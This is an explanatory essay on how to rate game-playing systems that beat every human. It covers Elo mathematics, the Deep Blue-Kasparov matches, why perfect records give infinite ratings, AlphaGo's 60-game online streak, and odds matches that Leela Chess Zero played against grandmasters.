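# Measuring a game-playing system that beats every human: handicaps, superhuman rivals and harder games

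## How playing strength is rated, and how Deep Blue scored

A chess or Go player's strength shows only in results against other players, which rating systems turn into a number. This works well when opponents of comparable strength exist, but no human now comes close to the best engines (programs that play a board game such as chess or Go). Magnus Carlsen, as world chess champion, reached a rating of 2882 in May 2014, while chess engines range far above 3000, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. When several systems all score at or near the maximum on a test, the test cannot separate them. This is called the ceiling effect, and it now limits matches against humans as a test of the best engines.

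Developers and researchers usually deal with the difficulty of measuring a system that beats every human in one of three ways. They give the system a handicap, such as a missing piece, rate it against other superhuman systems, or switch to a harder game. What each method fixes depends on what a rating is and what went wrong with it. The difficulty began with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played two matches against the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and 1997.

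### From results to a rating

Arpad Elo, a physics teacher in Wisconsin, designed the rating system that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960 and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) in 1970. Its central idea, as Elo (1978) explained in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, is that a difference between two ratings converts into an expected score, and a score converts back into a difference. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If players A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, A's expected score per game is:

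E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The expected score combines wins and draws, so 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would not change any prediction. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) sets out this point in general form. The numbers are therefore a convention. Elo kept 2000 as the upper level for a strong club player because American chess already used it. On the FIDE scale today, 2200 is the informal mark of a master, a grandmaster needs 2500, and only eleven players had ever reached 2800 when Regan wrote.

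Elo's own version used the normal distribution, and the American federation later switched to the logistic curve above. Statisticians know the logistic version as the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of winning depends only on the two players' strengths, and style, preparation and fatigue count only as noise.

After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the gap between their actual and expected scores. Under the rules of FIDE (2023), the change for a player who has reached 2400 is 10 times that gap, so beating an equally rated opponent adds 5 points.

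To go from a score to a rating difference, turn the formula round. If p is the fraction of the available points that a player scored, then:

D = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

Adding D to the opponents' rating gives the performance rating, which is the rating at which the player's expected score would equal the score actually made. Suppose someone scores 7.5 out of 10 against opponents who all have ratings of 2400. Then p is 0.75, p/(1 − p) is 3, and D comes to about 191, for a performance rating of 2591. (A score of 0 or 100% has no performance rating.)

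### The machine

IBM's team grew out of a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, whose machine Deep Thought was the first to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, in 1988. Deep Blue followed the same approach with far more hardware. The 1997 version had 30 processors directing 480 custom chess chips, and it examined 126 million positions a second on average during its longer searches in the match (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). In three minutes it could follow every line of play about 12 plies deep, a ply being one move by one side. It followed forcing lines to about 40 plies (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*). At the end of each line, an evaluation function scored the position using about 8,000 features, such as king safety and pawn structure, and the machine chose the move that led to the best score against the best replies. Grandmasters also prepared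 a book of about 4,000 opening positions by hand.

The 1996 version was a different machine with weaker specifications. It had 216 chips, searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, and recognised about 6,400 features. After the first match, Campbell and colleagues considered the search good enough and spent most of the following year on the evaluation function.

### Two matches

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in the opening game of their match in Philadelphia in February 1996, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. The score was 2–2 after four games. Kasparov then won the last two to take the match 4–2, with three wins, two draws and one loss. Hsu attributes those last two wins to Kasparov having found the machine's weaknesses by then. That fits poorly with a model that gives each player one fixed strength.

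The rematch took place in New York in May 1997. The game records at Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* show that Kasparov won game 1, Deep Blue won game 2, the next three games were drawn, and Deep Blue won game 6 in 19 moves after Kasparov made a mistake in the opening. Deep Blue won the match 3.5–2.5. The IBM team adjusted the weights of the evaluation function between games, so even the 1997 system was not quite the same from game to game. IBM then turned down a third match and retired the machine.

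Over two matches against Kasparov, Deep Blue won three games, lost four and drew five, so Kasparov finished ahead on total points, 6.5 to 5.5. People often misremember the computer as having won every game. IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's own history, claims only the first defeat of a reigning world champion by a computer in a match under standard tournament controls.

A rating holds only for a particular time control, meaning the thinking time allowed. In the Deep Blue games, each side had two hours for its first 40 moves. Computers do much better when the human has to hurry. They first beat a grandmaster at five-minute chess in 1977, but didn't beat one in a regulation game until 1988. Hsu also cites Viswanathan Anand, then the world's second-ranked player, who lost 4.5–1.5 to a PC program in fast games but beat it 1.5–0.5 in slower ones.

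### What the scores imply

Deep Blue had no official rating. When a rated player meets an unrated one, Elo's procedure uses the rated player as the standard. In 1996 Deep Blue scored 2 out of 6, so p/(1 − p) is 0.5 and the rating difference D is −120. (FIDE's conversion table gives −125 because it rounds the score to two digits and follows a slightly different curve.) In 1997 it scored 3.5 out of 6, so the ratio is 1.4 and D is +58.

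Kasparov was rated 2775 before the 1996 match, level with Vladimir Kramnik at the top of the list printed in The Independent's *Another K at the top*. He was rated 2795 for the 1997 rematch. *The Week in Chess 137* (Crowther, 1997) lists 2820 as his rating for July, two months after the rematch, though some accounts give that figure for the rematch itself. Against ratings of 2775 and 2795, the 1996 machine performed at about 2655 and the 1997 machine at about 2853. The team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, told Horgan in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that they had been aiming for "somewhere like 2,800".

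Over the two matches combined, Deep Blue scored 5.5 out of 12, which puts it 29 rating points below Kasparov. That figure averages two different machines, so it doesn't measure the strength of either one.

These numbers are not very reliable because they come from so few games. Elo's reliability table lists a standard deviation of 126.5 points for a performance over five games and 106.9 over seven, which puts six games at about 115. The usual 95% range is two standard deviations either side, so Deep Blue's 1997 result is consistent with a strength anywhere from roughly 170 points below Kasparov to 290 above him. Elo wanted at least thirty games before placing reasonable confidence in a rating. Under FIDE's current rules, neither match would count towards ratings, because one of the players was unrated.

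A simple calculation shows the same thing without rating theory. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of scoring at least 3.5 points in a six-game match, so a result like the one in 1997 is common between equals. Each also has a 19% chance of winning by 4–2 or better.

Single decisions also had a large effect on the result. In game 5 of the first match, Kasparov offered a draw at move 23, but the IBM team declined and Deep Blue lost. A draw there, with the other results unchanged, would have reduced the implied gap in 1996 from 120 points to 58. In game 2 of the rematch, Kasparov resigned a position he could have drawn by perpetual check, according to Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997), though the Chess Programming Wiki describes it only as "possibly drawn". If he had drawn that game and the other results had stayed the same, the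 match would have ended 3–3 and the implied gap would have been zero.

The estimated improvement from the first machine to the second is uncertain for the same reason. Their performance ratings differ by almost 200 points, but the standard deviation of a difference between two six-game performances is about 163. I don't doubt that the second machine was stronger, given its extra chips and reworked evaluation, but the match scores alone are weak evidence for it.

 

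Another method rates players on their moves instead of their results. Regan used a later engine, Rybka 3, to check the moves of both matches and converted their accuracy into ratings. Deep Blue rated 2915 in 1996 and 2850 in 1997, and Kasparov 2610 and 2585. On this evidence, Deep Blue played more accurately than Kasparov even in the 1996 match, which it lost 4–2, and did not improve between the matches. But the error bars are 190 to 260 points either way, and Regan cautions that the method really measures similarity to Rybka 3. He also cautions that it measures accuracy more than the difficulty of the problems a player sets the opponent, and Kasparov won in 1996 partly by setting the right problems.

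### Better, by how much, and how close to perfect

Newspapers treated the 1997 result as the answer to one question. There were at least three, and they need different evidence.

**Is the system better than the best human?** Schaeffer and Plaat, two computer scientists who followed the rematch, answered "not yet". They thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to take his chances. They also pointed out that Deep Blue had not faced the other leading grandmasters, some of whom might have suited it less. The answer depends only on whether the system's rating is higher than the best human's, so enough games against enough top players will settle it. Deep Blue never played those games, but other engines did. The scores below come from Regan's list of human–computer events, and the rating differences are calculated from the formula.

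| Year | Engine and opponent | Engine's score | Implied difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Deep Fritz v. Kramnik | 4 out of 8 | 0 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior v. Kasparov | 3 out of 6 | 0 |
| 2003 | Fritz X3D v. Kasparov | 2 out of 4 | 0 |
| 2005 | Hydra v. Michael Adams | 5.5 out of 6 | +417 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz v. Kramnik | 4 out of 6 | +120 |

Six years after Deep Blue, humans still played chess programs on even terms. In 2009, Pocket Fritz, a program running on a phone, scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament against human opponents.

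The rating formula can measure how much better the machine is only if the human takes some points off it. Hydra's +417 rests on a single draw. There are also few games to measure from. Regan estimates that forty years produced only a few hundred notable human–computer games at standard time controls, with at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. Engines play each other far more often, but those games do not connect them to the human rating pool, the set of players whose ratings are determined by their games with one another.

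**How far is it from perfect play?** Perfect play means always choosing a move that keeps the best result the position allows, whatever the reply. Neither Deep Blue nor Kasparov played perfectly in 1997. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Deep Blue could have drawn game 1 after the queens came off, it allowed the perpetual check in game 2, and Kasparov missed at least one win in game 4. The 3.5–2.5 score doesn't show these mistakes. Two players who make equally costly mistakes will split the points whether they err once a game or on every other move. The Elo scale is also open-ended, and no rating on it corresponds to perfect play.

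## Why a perfect score stops measuring strength

In a game, the ceiling effect can arise for two reasons. The opponents may be too weak, so a system that wins every game will still score 100% after it improves. The game itself may also set the limit, because a system that already plays perfectly cannot improve, whoever the opponent is.

A system can become too strong for its opponents to measure long before it plays perfectly. Human opponents could hardly measure Hydra after it scored 5.5 out of 6 in June 2005 against Michael Adams, then the world's seventh-ranked player, but it was still far from perfect play. The chess writer Mig Greengard pointed out in ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) that humans with laptops had beaten it badly in a tournament that allowed computer help. El Ajedrecista, an early Spanish automaton, played only the ending of king and rook against king, and it always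 won. Even a perfect opponent could not have lowered its score, but that score is weak evidence of its strength, because correct play always wins that ending and any decent club player would have matched it.

Researchers who test language models have run into the same problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when the top scores are too close to tell apart statistically and near the best score observed. The researchers found that nearly half of 60 widely used tests were saturated. Their definition doesn't mention human level, since systems can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another. Similarly, in chess in 1997, Deep Blue had caught up with Kasparov, but he was still taking points off it, so more games would have given a better measurement.

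Their method needs a small correction when scores are almost perfect, and ratings need a similar one. The method compares the gap between the top scores with the expected error in a score, which depends on s(1 − s), where s is the score. At s = 1 the error is zero, so they add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

### Why the best-fitting rating is infinite

Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, introduced the Bradley–Terry model behind Elo ratings in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Newman recounts in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022). It gives each player i a strength πi, and the chance that i beats j is:

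P(i beats j) = πi / (πi + πj)

A player's Elo rating is 400 × log10(πi) plus a constant. To fit the model by maximum likelihood, a statistician looks for the strengths πi that make the observed results most probable.

Suppose a system wins all six of its games against one opponent. If the two were equally strong, the chance of that result would be 1.6%. With a rating lead of 200 points it would be 19%, with 400 points 56%, with 800 points 94%, and with 1,200 points 99.4%. The probability keeps rising as the lead grows, so the best-fitting lead is infinite.

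If the result is instead 5–1, its probability rises with the rating lead up to 280 points and then falls, because a huge lead makes the one loss almost impossible.

Butler and Whelan (2000) note in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that, at the best fit, each player's expected number of wins equals the actual number. No finite lead can meet this condition for a system that wins all six of its games, because its expected total would always be below six.

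Rating software can hide the problem. Most programs start from a guess and improve it step by step, and Newman shows that Zermelo's original method would need infinitely many steps to give an undefeated player the correct value. According to Butler and Whelan, when such a program reaches its step limit, it is usually because some of the ratings don't exist. If the program prints its last guess anyway, the undefeated player gets a large but plausible finite rating that depends on when the program stopped.

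### Ford's condition

A rating can also be infinite even when no player has a perfect record. If three engines regularly beat one another but never lose to a human, the rating gap between the engines and the humans has no finite value.

In 1957, the mathematician L. R. Ford showed that finite ratings exist exactly when the players cannot be split into two groups so that one group won every game between them. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) also states this condition in terms of chains. For any two players, a chain of wins must lead from each to the other. If B beat C and C beat A, for example, a chain leads from B to A.

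Three players are enough to show how this works. In both tournaments below, each pair plays two games.

| Tournament | A v. B | A v. C | B v. C | Best-fitting ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins every game | 2–0 | 2–0 | 1–1 | A infinitely far above B and C, who are level |
| C beats A once | 2–0 | 1–1 | 1–1 | A 131 points above C, and C 131 above B |

When A wins every game, no chain of wins leads from B or C back to A. C's one win over A creates that chain. Because B beat C and C beat A, the gap between A and B can also be calculated as 263 points, even though B never beat A.

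The same idea applies to each pair of players. If chains of wins run both ways between them, the model gives each player a chance of winning strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain runs only one way, the model gives the player at the top a chance of exactly 1. If no chain connects them, Butler and Whelan call the probability "arbitrary", meaning that every value from 0 to 1 fits the results equally well.

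A draw also links two players in both directions if it counts as half a win for each. Adams drew one game against Hydra, which left Hydra with a lead of 417 points. If Adams had drawn one more, the lead would have been 280 points, and if Hydra had won every game, the lead would have had no finite value.

Measurement gets harder well before the score reaches 100%. In Bong and Rinaldo's analysis, the information a game gives about the gap between two players depends on p(1 − p), where p is the stronger player's chance of winning. This product is 0.25 for equal players, 0.083 for players 400 points apart, and just under 0.01 for players 800 points apart. Measuring an 800-point lead therefore takes about 25 times as many games as measuring the gap between equal players to the same precision.

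### Patching the formula

Rating organisations still have to assign a rating difference to a perfect score. FIDE calls this difference "necessarily indeterminate" and uses 800 by convention, whether the player won one game or a hundred. For a 99% score, its table gives 677, while the logistic formula gives 798.

Top players already on FIDE's list meet a different limit. Because FIDE rounds expected scores to two digits, a player more than 735 points ahead of an opponent has an expected score of 1.00, and winning adds nothing to their rating. (For players below 2650, FIDE counts any lead over 400 points as 400, so they never get that far.)

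Another common fix is to add fictitious games. For a player's first rating, FIDE adds two draws against imaginary opponents rated 1800. The English Chess Federation (ECF) adds one draw against a dummy opponent whose rating depends on the new player's title or age. Suppose three newcomers each win six games out of six against opponents rated 2000. Under the ECF's rules, a ten-year-old gets a rating of 2279, an untitled adult 2393 and a grandmaster 2493. The whole difference comes from the dummy's rating. This may be a sensible way to place newcomers, since a grandmaster probably is stronger than a ten-year-old, but it uses information from outside the games.

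Newman uses a Bayesian prior, which is an assumption about a player's strength before any games. He assumes that the player's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In terms of strength, the prior is π/(π + 1)², which is the chance of beating an average player, π/(π + 1), multiplied by the chance of losing to one, 1/(π + 1). The prior therefore has the same effect as adding one win and one loss against an average player.

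The next table applies these methods to perfect scores against a single opponent. It uses the logistic formula and gives the imaginary opponents the same rating as the real one.

| Record | FIDE's convention | One added draw | One added win and one added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 800 | 446 | 338 |
| 60–0 | 800 | 833 | 714 |
| 100–0 | 800 | 921 | 802 |

For the 6–0 record, the answers run from 338 to 800, and nothing in the six games favours one over another.

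The size of the addition matters just as much. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) studies methods that add a small fraction of a win to each side. Adding a tenth of a win each way to a 6–0 record gives a lead of 714 points, and adding a hundredth gives 1,112. Using the smaller fraction raises the lead about as much as winning ten times as many games would.

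The size of the added fraction can also change the order of the players. Yan describes four players, of whom players 1 and 2 never lost to players 3 and 4. An earlier method adds the fraction to every pair, including pairs that never met. It ranks player 2 above player 4 when the fraction is a tenth of a win, but below player 4 when it is half a win. Yan's own version adds the fraction only to pairs that have played, and it kept the same order for all six values he tried. The gaps still varied widely. Player 1 was rated 120 points above player 3 with the largest addition and about 1,320 above with the smallest.

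Jeff Sonas, a chess statistician, adjusted for the number of games in a different way. He told ChessBase that Hydra's raw performance against Adams was above 3000, but that a score of 55 out of 60 would have given the same figure and been far more impressive. His own method rated Hydra's performance at about 2850, Deep Blue's in its 1997 match at 2806, and Bobby Fischer's in his 6–0 win over Bent Larsen in 1971 at 2887. The usual formula gives no finite performance rating for Fischer's match. Sonas is surely right that a longer match should count for more, but the final rating depends on how much more weight one chooses to give it.

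### What a run of wins does establish

A perfect record can't tell you how big the lead is, but it can rule out small leads. Suppose a system has the same chance p of winning each game, the games are independent and none is drawn. The chance of n straight wins is then pⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the smallest lead that is still reasonably consistent with the record:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

The rating formula then converts p into a lead in Elo points.

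| Record | Chance of winning each game, at least | Lead in Elo points, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 61% | 75 |
| 60–0 | 95% | 516 |
| 100–0 | 97% | 607 |

These are one-sided 95% lower bounds, with no upper bound. For long runs, ten times as many wins raises the bound by about 400 points. Establishing a lead of 800 points, the figure FIDE lists for any perfect score, takes roughly 300 straight wins, and establishing a lead of 1,200 takes about 3,000.

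Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, an anonymous account using the names Magister and Master won 60 straight games against professional Go players on two online servers. Its opponents included Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo* (Bambusch, 2017) reported that the account belonged to AlphaGo, the Go program made by the AI company DeepMind.

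CGTN's *Who's next?* counts 61 games, because a network dropout turned one into a draw. Counting that draw in the score would have made Master's lead finite, as adding the ECF's dummy draw does. A score of 60.5 out of 61 corresponds to a lead of 833 points.

The bound of 516 points calls for caution because it comes from fast games, which favour the computer. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, described them as "unofficial online games at fast time controls" (American Go E-Journal, *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister*, 2017). In most of them, players had 20 or 30 seconds a move for nearly the whole game.

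The bound also treats the 60 games as if they were all against one typical opponent, although the professionals differed greatly in strength. Master played Ke Jie only three times online and won all three. A 3–0 score gives a lower bound of −94 points, so those games alone don't establish that Master was the stronger player. It beat him 3–0 again in a match in May 2017, and the combined 6–0 raises the bound to 75 points. Few people who follow Go would doubt that the real gap was much larger, but they judge by the other games and the quality of the moves.

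It also matters whether the games are independent. If an engine always answers the same moves in the same way, and its opponents repeat a losing line, sixty wins could be no more evidence of strength than one. Master's games at least differed from one another.

A perfect score is also insensitive to small changes in strength. In two of the online games, Master's operator accidentally entered a move that the program hadn't chosen, and Master still won both.

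For the same reason, two systems can't be ranked by their perfect records. If one engine were 800 points above its human opponents and another 1,200 points above them, the stronger engine would score 91% against the weaker one. Against the humans, the weaker engine would have a 55% chance of winning 60 straight games and the stronger one a 94% chance, so both would finish 60–0 about half the time (52%).

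A longer perfect record doesn't show that an engine is stronger, either. An engine with a 100–0 record has a higher lower bound on its strength than one with a 60–0 record, but it may simply have played more games. Ford's condition fails because chains of wins lead from each engine to the humans, but none leads from the humans back to an engine or from one engine to the other. The results therefore don't determine the engines' chances against each other until they meet or some other player scores points against them.

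### When humans reached the limit in chess

The chess matches after Deep Blue show roughly when human opponents stopped being useful for measurement. Three matches in 2002 and 2003 were drawn. Vladimir Kramnik won games 2 and 3 against Deep Fritz in Bahrain, and the program won games 5 and 6. Kasparov and Deep Junior won one game each and drew four. Kasparov and Fritz X3D won one each and drew two. Because both sides won games in every match, Ford's condition held and each match gave a finite rating difference, though a very imprecise one.

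IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) places the turning point at a tournament in Bilbao in October 2004, where the computers Hydra, Fritz and Deep Junior beat three leading grandmasters 8.5–3.5. Hydra and Fritz each scored 3.5 out of 4, with Fritz running on a laptop. The only human win came from Sergey Karjakin, the lowest-rated of the grandmasters, who beat Deep Junior.

Hydra played Adams the following June. Newborn (2011) wrote in *Beyond Deep Blue* that this was perhaps the first major match in which an engine beat a top grandmaster so heavily. Adams got his only draw from an essentially lost position.

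The score probably exaggerates the gap between Hydra and the best-prepared humans. Kramnik could practise against a copy of Deep Fritz for months before their 2002 match. The grandmaster John Nunn told ChessBase that Adams had no such chance, because Hydra was a special machine that had played few games. Greengard added that Adams was out of form and didn't seem to have prepared specially. He wrote that nobody really knew how strong Hydra was after such a one-sided result, "other than 'damn strong.'" He thought a narrow win over a well-prepared Adams would have been more convincing.

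The last known human win against a top chess engine under normal tournament conditions came on 21 November 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov, a former FIDE world champion, beat Fritz in a team event in Bilbao.

A year later Kramnik, by then the undisputed world champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in Bonn (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). He had received a copy of the program about six weeks earlier, so poor access is a weaker excuse here than it was for Adams. But much of the margin came from one move in game 2, when Kramnik overlooked a threat of immediate checkmate in an even position. If he had drawn that game, the match would have ended 3.5–2.5, the same score as Deep Blue's win in 1997, and Deep Fritz's implied rating lead would have been 58 points instead of 120.

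Kramnik won none of the six games but drew four, so he still scored a third of the points. On this evidence, humans stopped winning against the best engines around the end of 2005 but kept drawing for some time afterwards. In September 2008 Vadim Milov, a grandmaster rated 2705, drew one of two games on level terms with Rybka, then the leading engine. Nobody can say exactly when the draws would have stopped, because the Bonn match was the last major human-computer match on level terms.

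Newborn set out to write a book about the matches of 2002, 2003 and 2006. By the time he finished it in 2010, most of the chapters were about engines playing each other, because he no longer saw much doubt about whether humans or machines were better. He was now interested in which engine was best and "how much better it can get".

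## Chess odds: starting the machine without a piece

Humans no longer score against the best chess engines in level games, so those games no longer measure the engines' strength. In an odds game, the engine starts without a knight, a rook or even its queen, while the human has a full set of pieces. The organisers adjust the handicap until the human scores about half the points. Once both sides are winning games, the rating formula gives a finite rating difference again.

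One way to state the result is to fix the human and report the handicap, for example that an engine is level with strong grandmasters when it gives them a knight. The other is to fix the handicap and report the break-even rating, which is the human rating needed to score 50% against a given system at a given handicap and time limit. The second is more precise because rating points are a finer scale than chess pieces.

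Suppose the engine's rating in games without a handicap is Re, and the handicap lowers its performance by h rating points. It then performs like a player rated Re − h, which is the break-even rating. The games measure only that difference, so they can't distinguish a very strong engine with a large handicap from a weaker engine with a small one. The formula also assumes that h is the same for every opponent, and the evidence below suggests that it isn't.

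### From Rybka to Leela

Joel Benjamin, a former US champion who advised IBM during Deep Blue's 1997 match, played odds matches against the engine Rybka in 2007 and 2008 and against Komodo, another leading engine, in 2017. A later version, Komodo Dragon, gave knight odds in three matches against grandmasters. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that it won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. It scored a third of the points, which corresponds to playing 120 rating points below its opponents.

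The recent matches all involve Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Volunteers run versions of it as bots on the free chess site Lichess, with separate bots for different handicaps. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who previously worked on Komodo, hosts most of them on his home computers and tunes their settings. Many of the figures below come from Kaufman, who has a stake in the project.

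Time controls matter a great deal in odds games. A control of 3+2 gives each player three minutes plus two seconds a move. One-minute games are called bullet, games at about 3+2 are blitz, games of roughly ten minutes or more are rapid, and games of an hour or more are classical.

The first of these matches, in March 2024, was partly meant to find how much time a strong grandmaster needs for balanced chances at knight odds (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM David Navara*, 2024). Navara, rated 2688, won the first two games, played at 5+3, and then cut his own time to make the match closer. He scored 4.5 out of 6 at 3+2 but only half a point from two games at 3+1, and won 7–3 overall. In the month before the match, the bot had scored 92% without its queen's knight against Lichess players with an average rating of 2389. Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 games and settling on five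 rules, such as exchanging queens when possible and keeping the position quiet (Sadler, *GM David Navara*, 2024).

In December 2024 Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, faced a bot with a network trained specially for odds. He scored 2 out of 10 at 3+2 and 2.5 out of 4 in the slower games. The bot's score at 3+2 therefore rose from 25% against Navara to 80% against Liang, a gain of about 430 points by the rating formula. With only sixteen games, the standard error is about 170 points, but the improvement is unlikely to be luck. Level games against the same players would probably not have revealed it, because both versions of the bot would have won nearly all of them.

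Benjamin then played eight games at 60+30 in January 2025. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) billed this as the first knight-odds exhibition match at a classical time control. Benjamin, rated 2473, won the first two games and took the match 4.5–3.5. After the first day the operators raised the bot's search limit from 20,000 positions a move to 30,000, so the score combines results from two settings. Kaufman (2025) adds in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that the bot scored evenly without its king's knight but struggled without its queen's knight, which suggests that the size of the handicap depends on which knight is removed.

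The bot was doing much better in fast games. The day after that match ended, Fabiano Caruana, then the world's second-ranked player, lost 8.5–0.5 to it at 3+2. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, played 16 games at knight odds in May, winning one, drawing two and losing 13. At the end of June he tried rook odds and lost 9.5–4.5.

| Date | Opponent | Handicap | Time control | Leela's score | Implied difference |
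|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Navara | Knight | 5+3 to 3+1 | 3 out of 10 | −147 |
| December 2024 | Liang | Knight | 3+2 and slower | 9.5 out of 14 | +130 |
| January 2025 | Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 3.5 out of 8 | −44 |
| January 2025 | Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 8.5 out of 9 | +492 |
| May 2025 | Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 14 out of 16 | +338 |
| June 2025 | Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5 out of 14 | +130 |

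Nakamura's 12.5% at knight odds was a good result compared with his peers'. Players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4%, with no wins, in 80 earlier games against the same version (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Blitz at knight odds now had the same ceiling effect as level chess twenty years before, but this time it was easy to fix by removing a more valuable piece.

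Giving Nakamura rook odds instead of knight odds cut his deficit by about 200 points. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected a bigger difference. The comparison is imperfect because Nakamura had White in eight of the fourteen rook-odds games, which helped him, and the bot had a faster graphics card, which helped it a little.

### How an engine plays well from a lost position

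An ordinary engine looks for the move that does best against the opponent's best replies. When the engine is a knight or more down, almost every move loses against those replies, so this method gives it little basis for choosing between them. It may then exchange pieces and lose slowly, when a riskier move would give a human far more chances to go wrong. Leela's developers addressed this problem in three steps.

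The first was contempt, a setting that makes an engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Leela's neural network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position. Its contempt feature, described in Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023), adjusts those estimates for a difference in strength between the players. Sadler, in *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, compares it to telling the engine that the opponent is 400 points weaker and asking for the openings with the best winning chances. The first knight-odds bot used a bigger gap, with the human set at 2800 and Leela at 3300, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023).

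In the project's first year, which included the loss to Navara, the developers used contempt alone. They then trained networks on odds games. A Leela network played a piece down against another network that imitated strong human players. The two never swapped sides, so the network trained on their games learned odds play for one colour and human play for the other. Each network trained on between 100,000 and 500,000 games, according to Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. That was enough because the developers started from a strong existing network. Starting from scratch would have taken millions of games.

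The third step, search contempt, arrived in February 2025 and changed how the engine looks ahead. Leela builds its search one position at a time. On each pass it follows the moves with the highest value of Q + U, where Q is the average result found so far after a move and U is a bonus for moves that it has explored little:

U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here P is the network's first guess at how likely the move is, and c is a constant. P counts for a lot early in the search, but Q outweighs it as the visits add up. The search then concentrates on the moves that are best for whichever side is to play.

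Suppose Leela's search is examining a trap. The human's natural reply, a capture, loses, but a quiet king move refutes the trap. At first the search mostly tries the capture, because the network gives it a high probability. With more visits it finds the king move, sends nearly all further visits there, and rates the trap as worthless, which would be correct against another engine.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) stops this process partway, but only for the opponent's moves. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to play, the search freezes the proportions and from then on picks the opponent's replies there at random in those proportions. If the first ten visits went seven to the capture and three to the king move, the search keeps picking the capture 70% of the time, however bad it turns out to be. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the trap keeps a value of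 0.7 instead of sinking towards zero. Leela's own moves still get the full search, so it plans against an opponent that calculates less deeply than it does.

Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against one fixed opponent. Nodes are the positions searched for each move.

| Nodes per move | Win percentage, ordinary search | Win percentage, search contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4 | 36.8 |
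| 800 | 35.3 | 57.8 |
| 20,000 | 25.4 | 81.7 |

Leela played worse at queen odds when ordinary search went beyond about 800 nodes. Joshi explains that it began to play more like a normal engine, and normal engines are weaker at odds. The operators had therefore capped the search at around 800 nodes for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. Search contempt removed the decline and added about 150 rating points against humans online.

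Freezing the opponent's replies so early also made Leela blunder, so the developers later split the search between the two methods. Kolby McGowan, one of the developers, says that if Leela searches long enough, it still finds the replies that refute its own tricks.

### Rook odds in Jerusalem

On 29 November 2025, 19 players played the Leela bots at a Jerusalem chess club, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Prize money gave the players a reason to try hard, and playing together in one place ruled out cheating, which makes this a stricter test than ordinary online games. The standard handicap was a rook, whereas a similar event some years earlier had used Komodo with a knight handicap.

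The humans played with classical time controls and mostly used real boards, entering their moves on Lichess when ready. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. The rook-odds players had ratings from 1900 to 2463. Each player was scheduled to play two games, and the winners of first-round games at rook odds moved on to knight odds.

In the 31 rook-odds games, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives its opponents' average rating as 2166 and Leela's performance rating as 2321. The 155-point difference follows from Leela's score of 22 out of 31, since 400 × log10(22/9) = 155.

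With 31 games, the margin of error is roughly 110 points either way. The 2321 figure may be too low. The organisers thought the field was stronger than its ratings, because 12 of the 17 rook-odds players were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise.

Leela scored 11.5 out of 17 against titled players, a performance rating of 2417, and 10.5 out of 14 against the rest, a performance rating of about 2210. The published totals imply that the titled players' ratings averaged about 2290 and the others' about 2015. The same bot, on the same day and at the same handicap, therefore performed about 200 points better against the stronger players.

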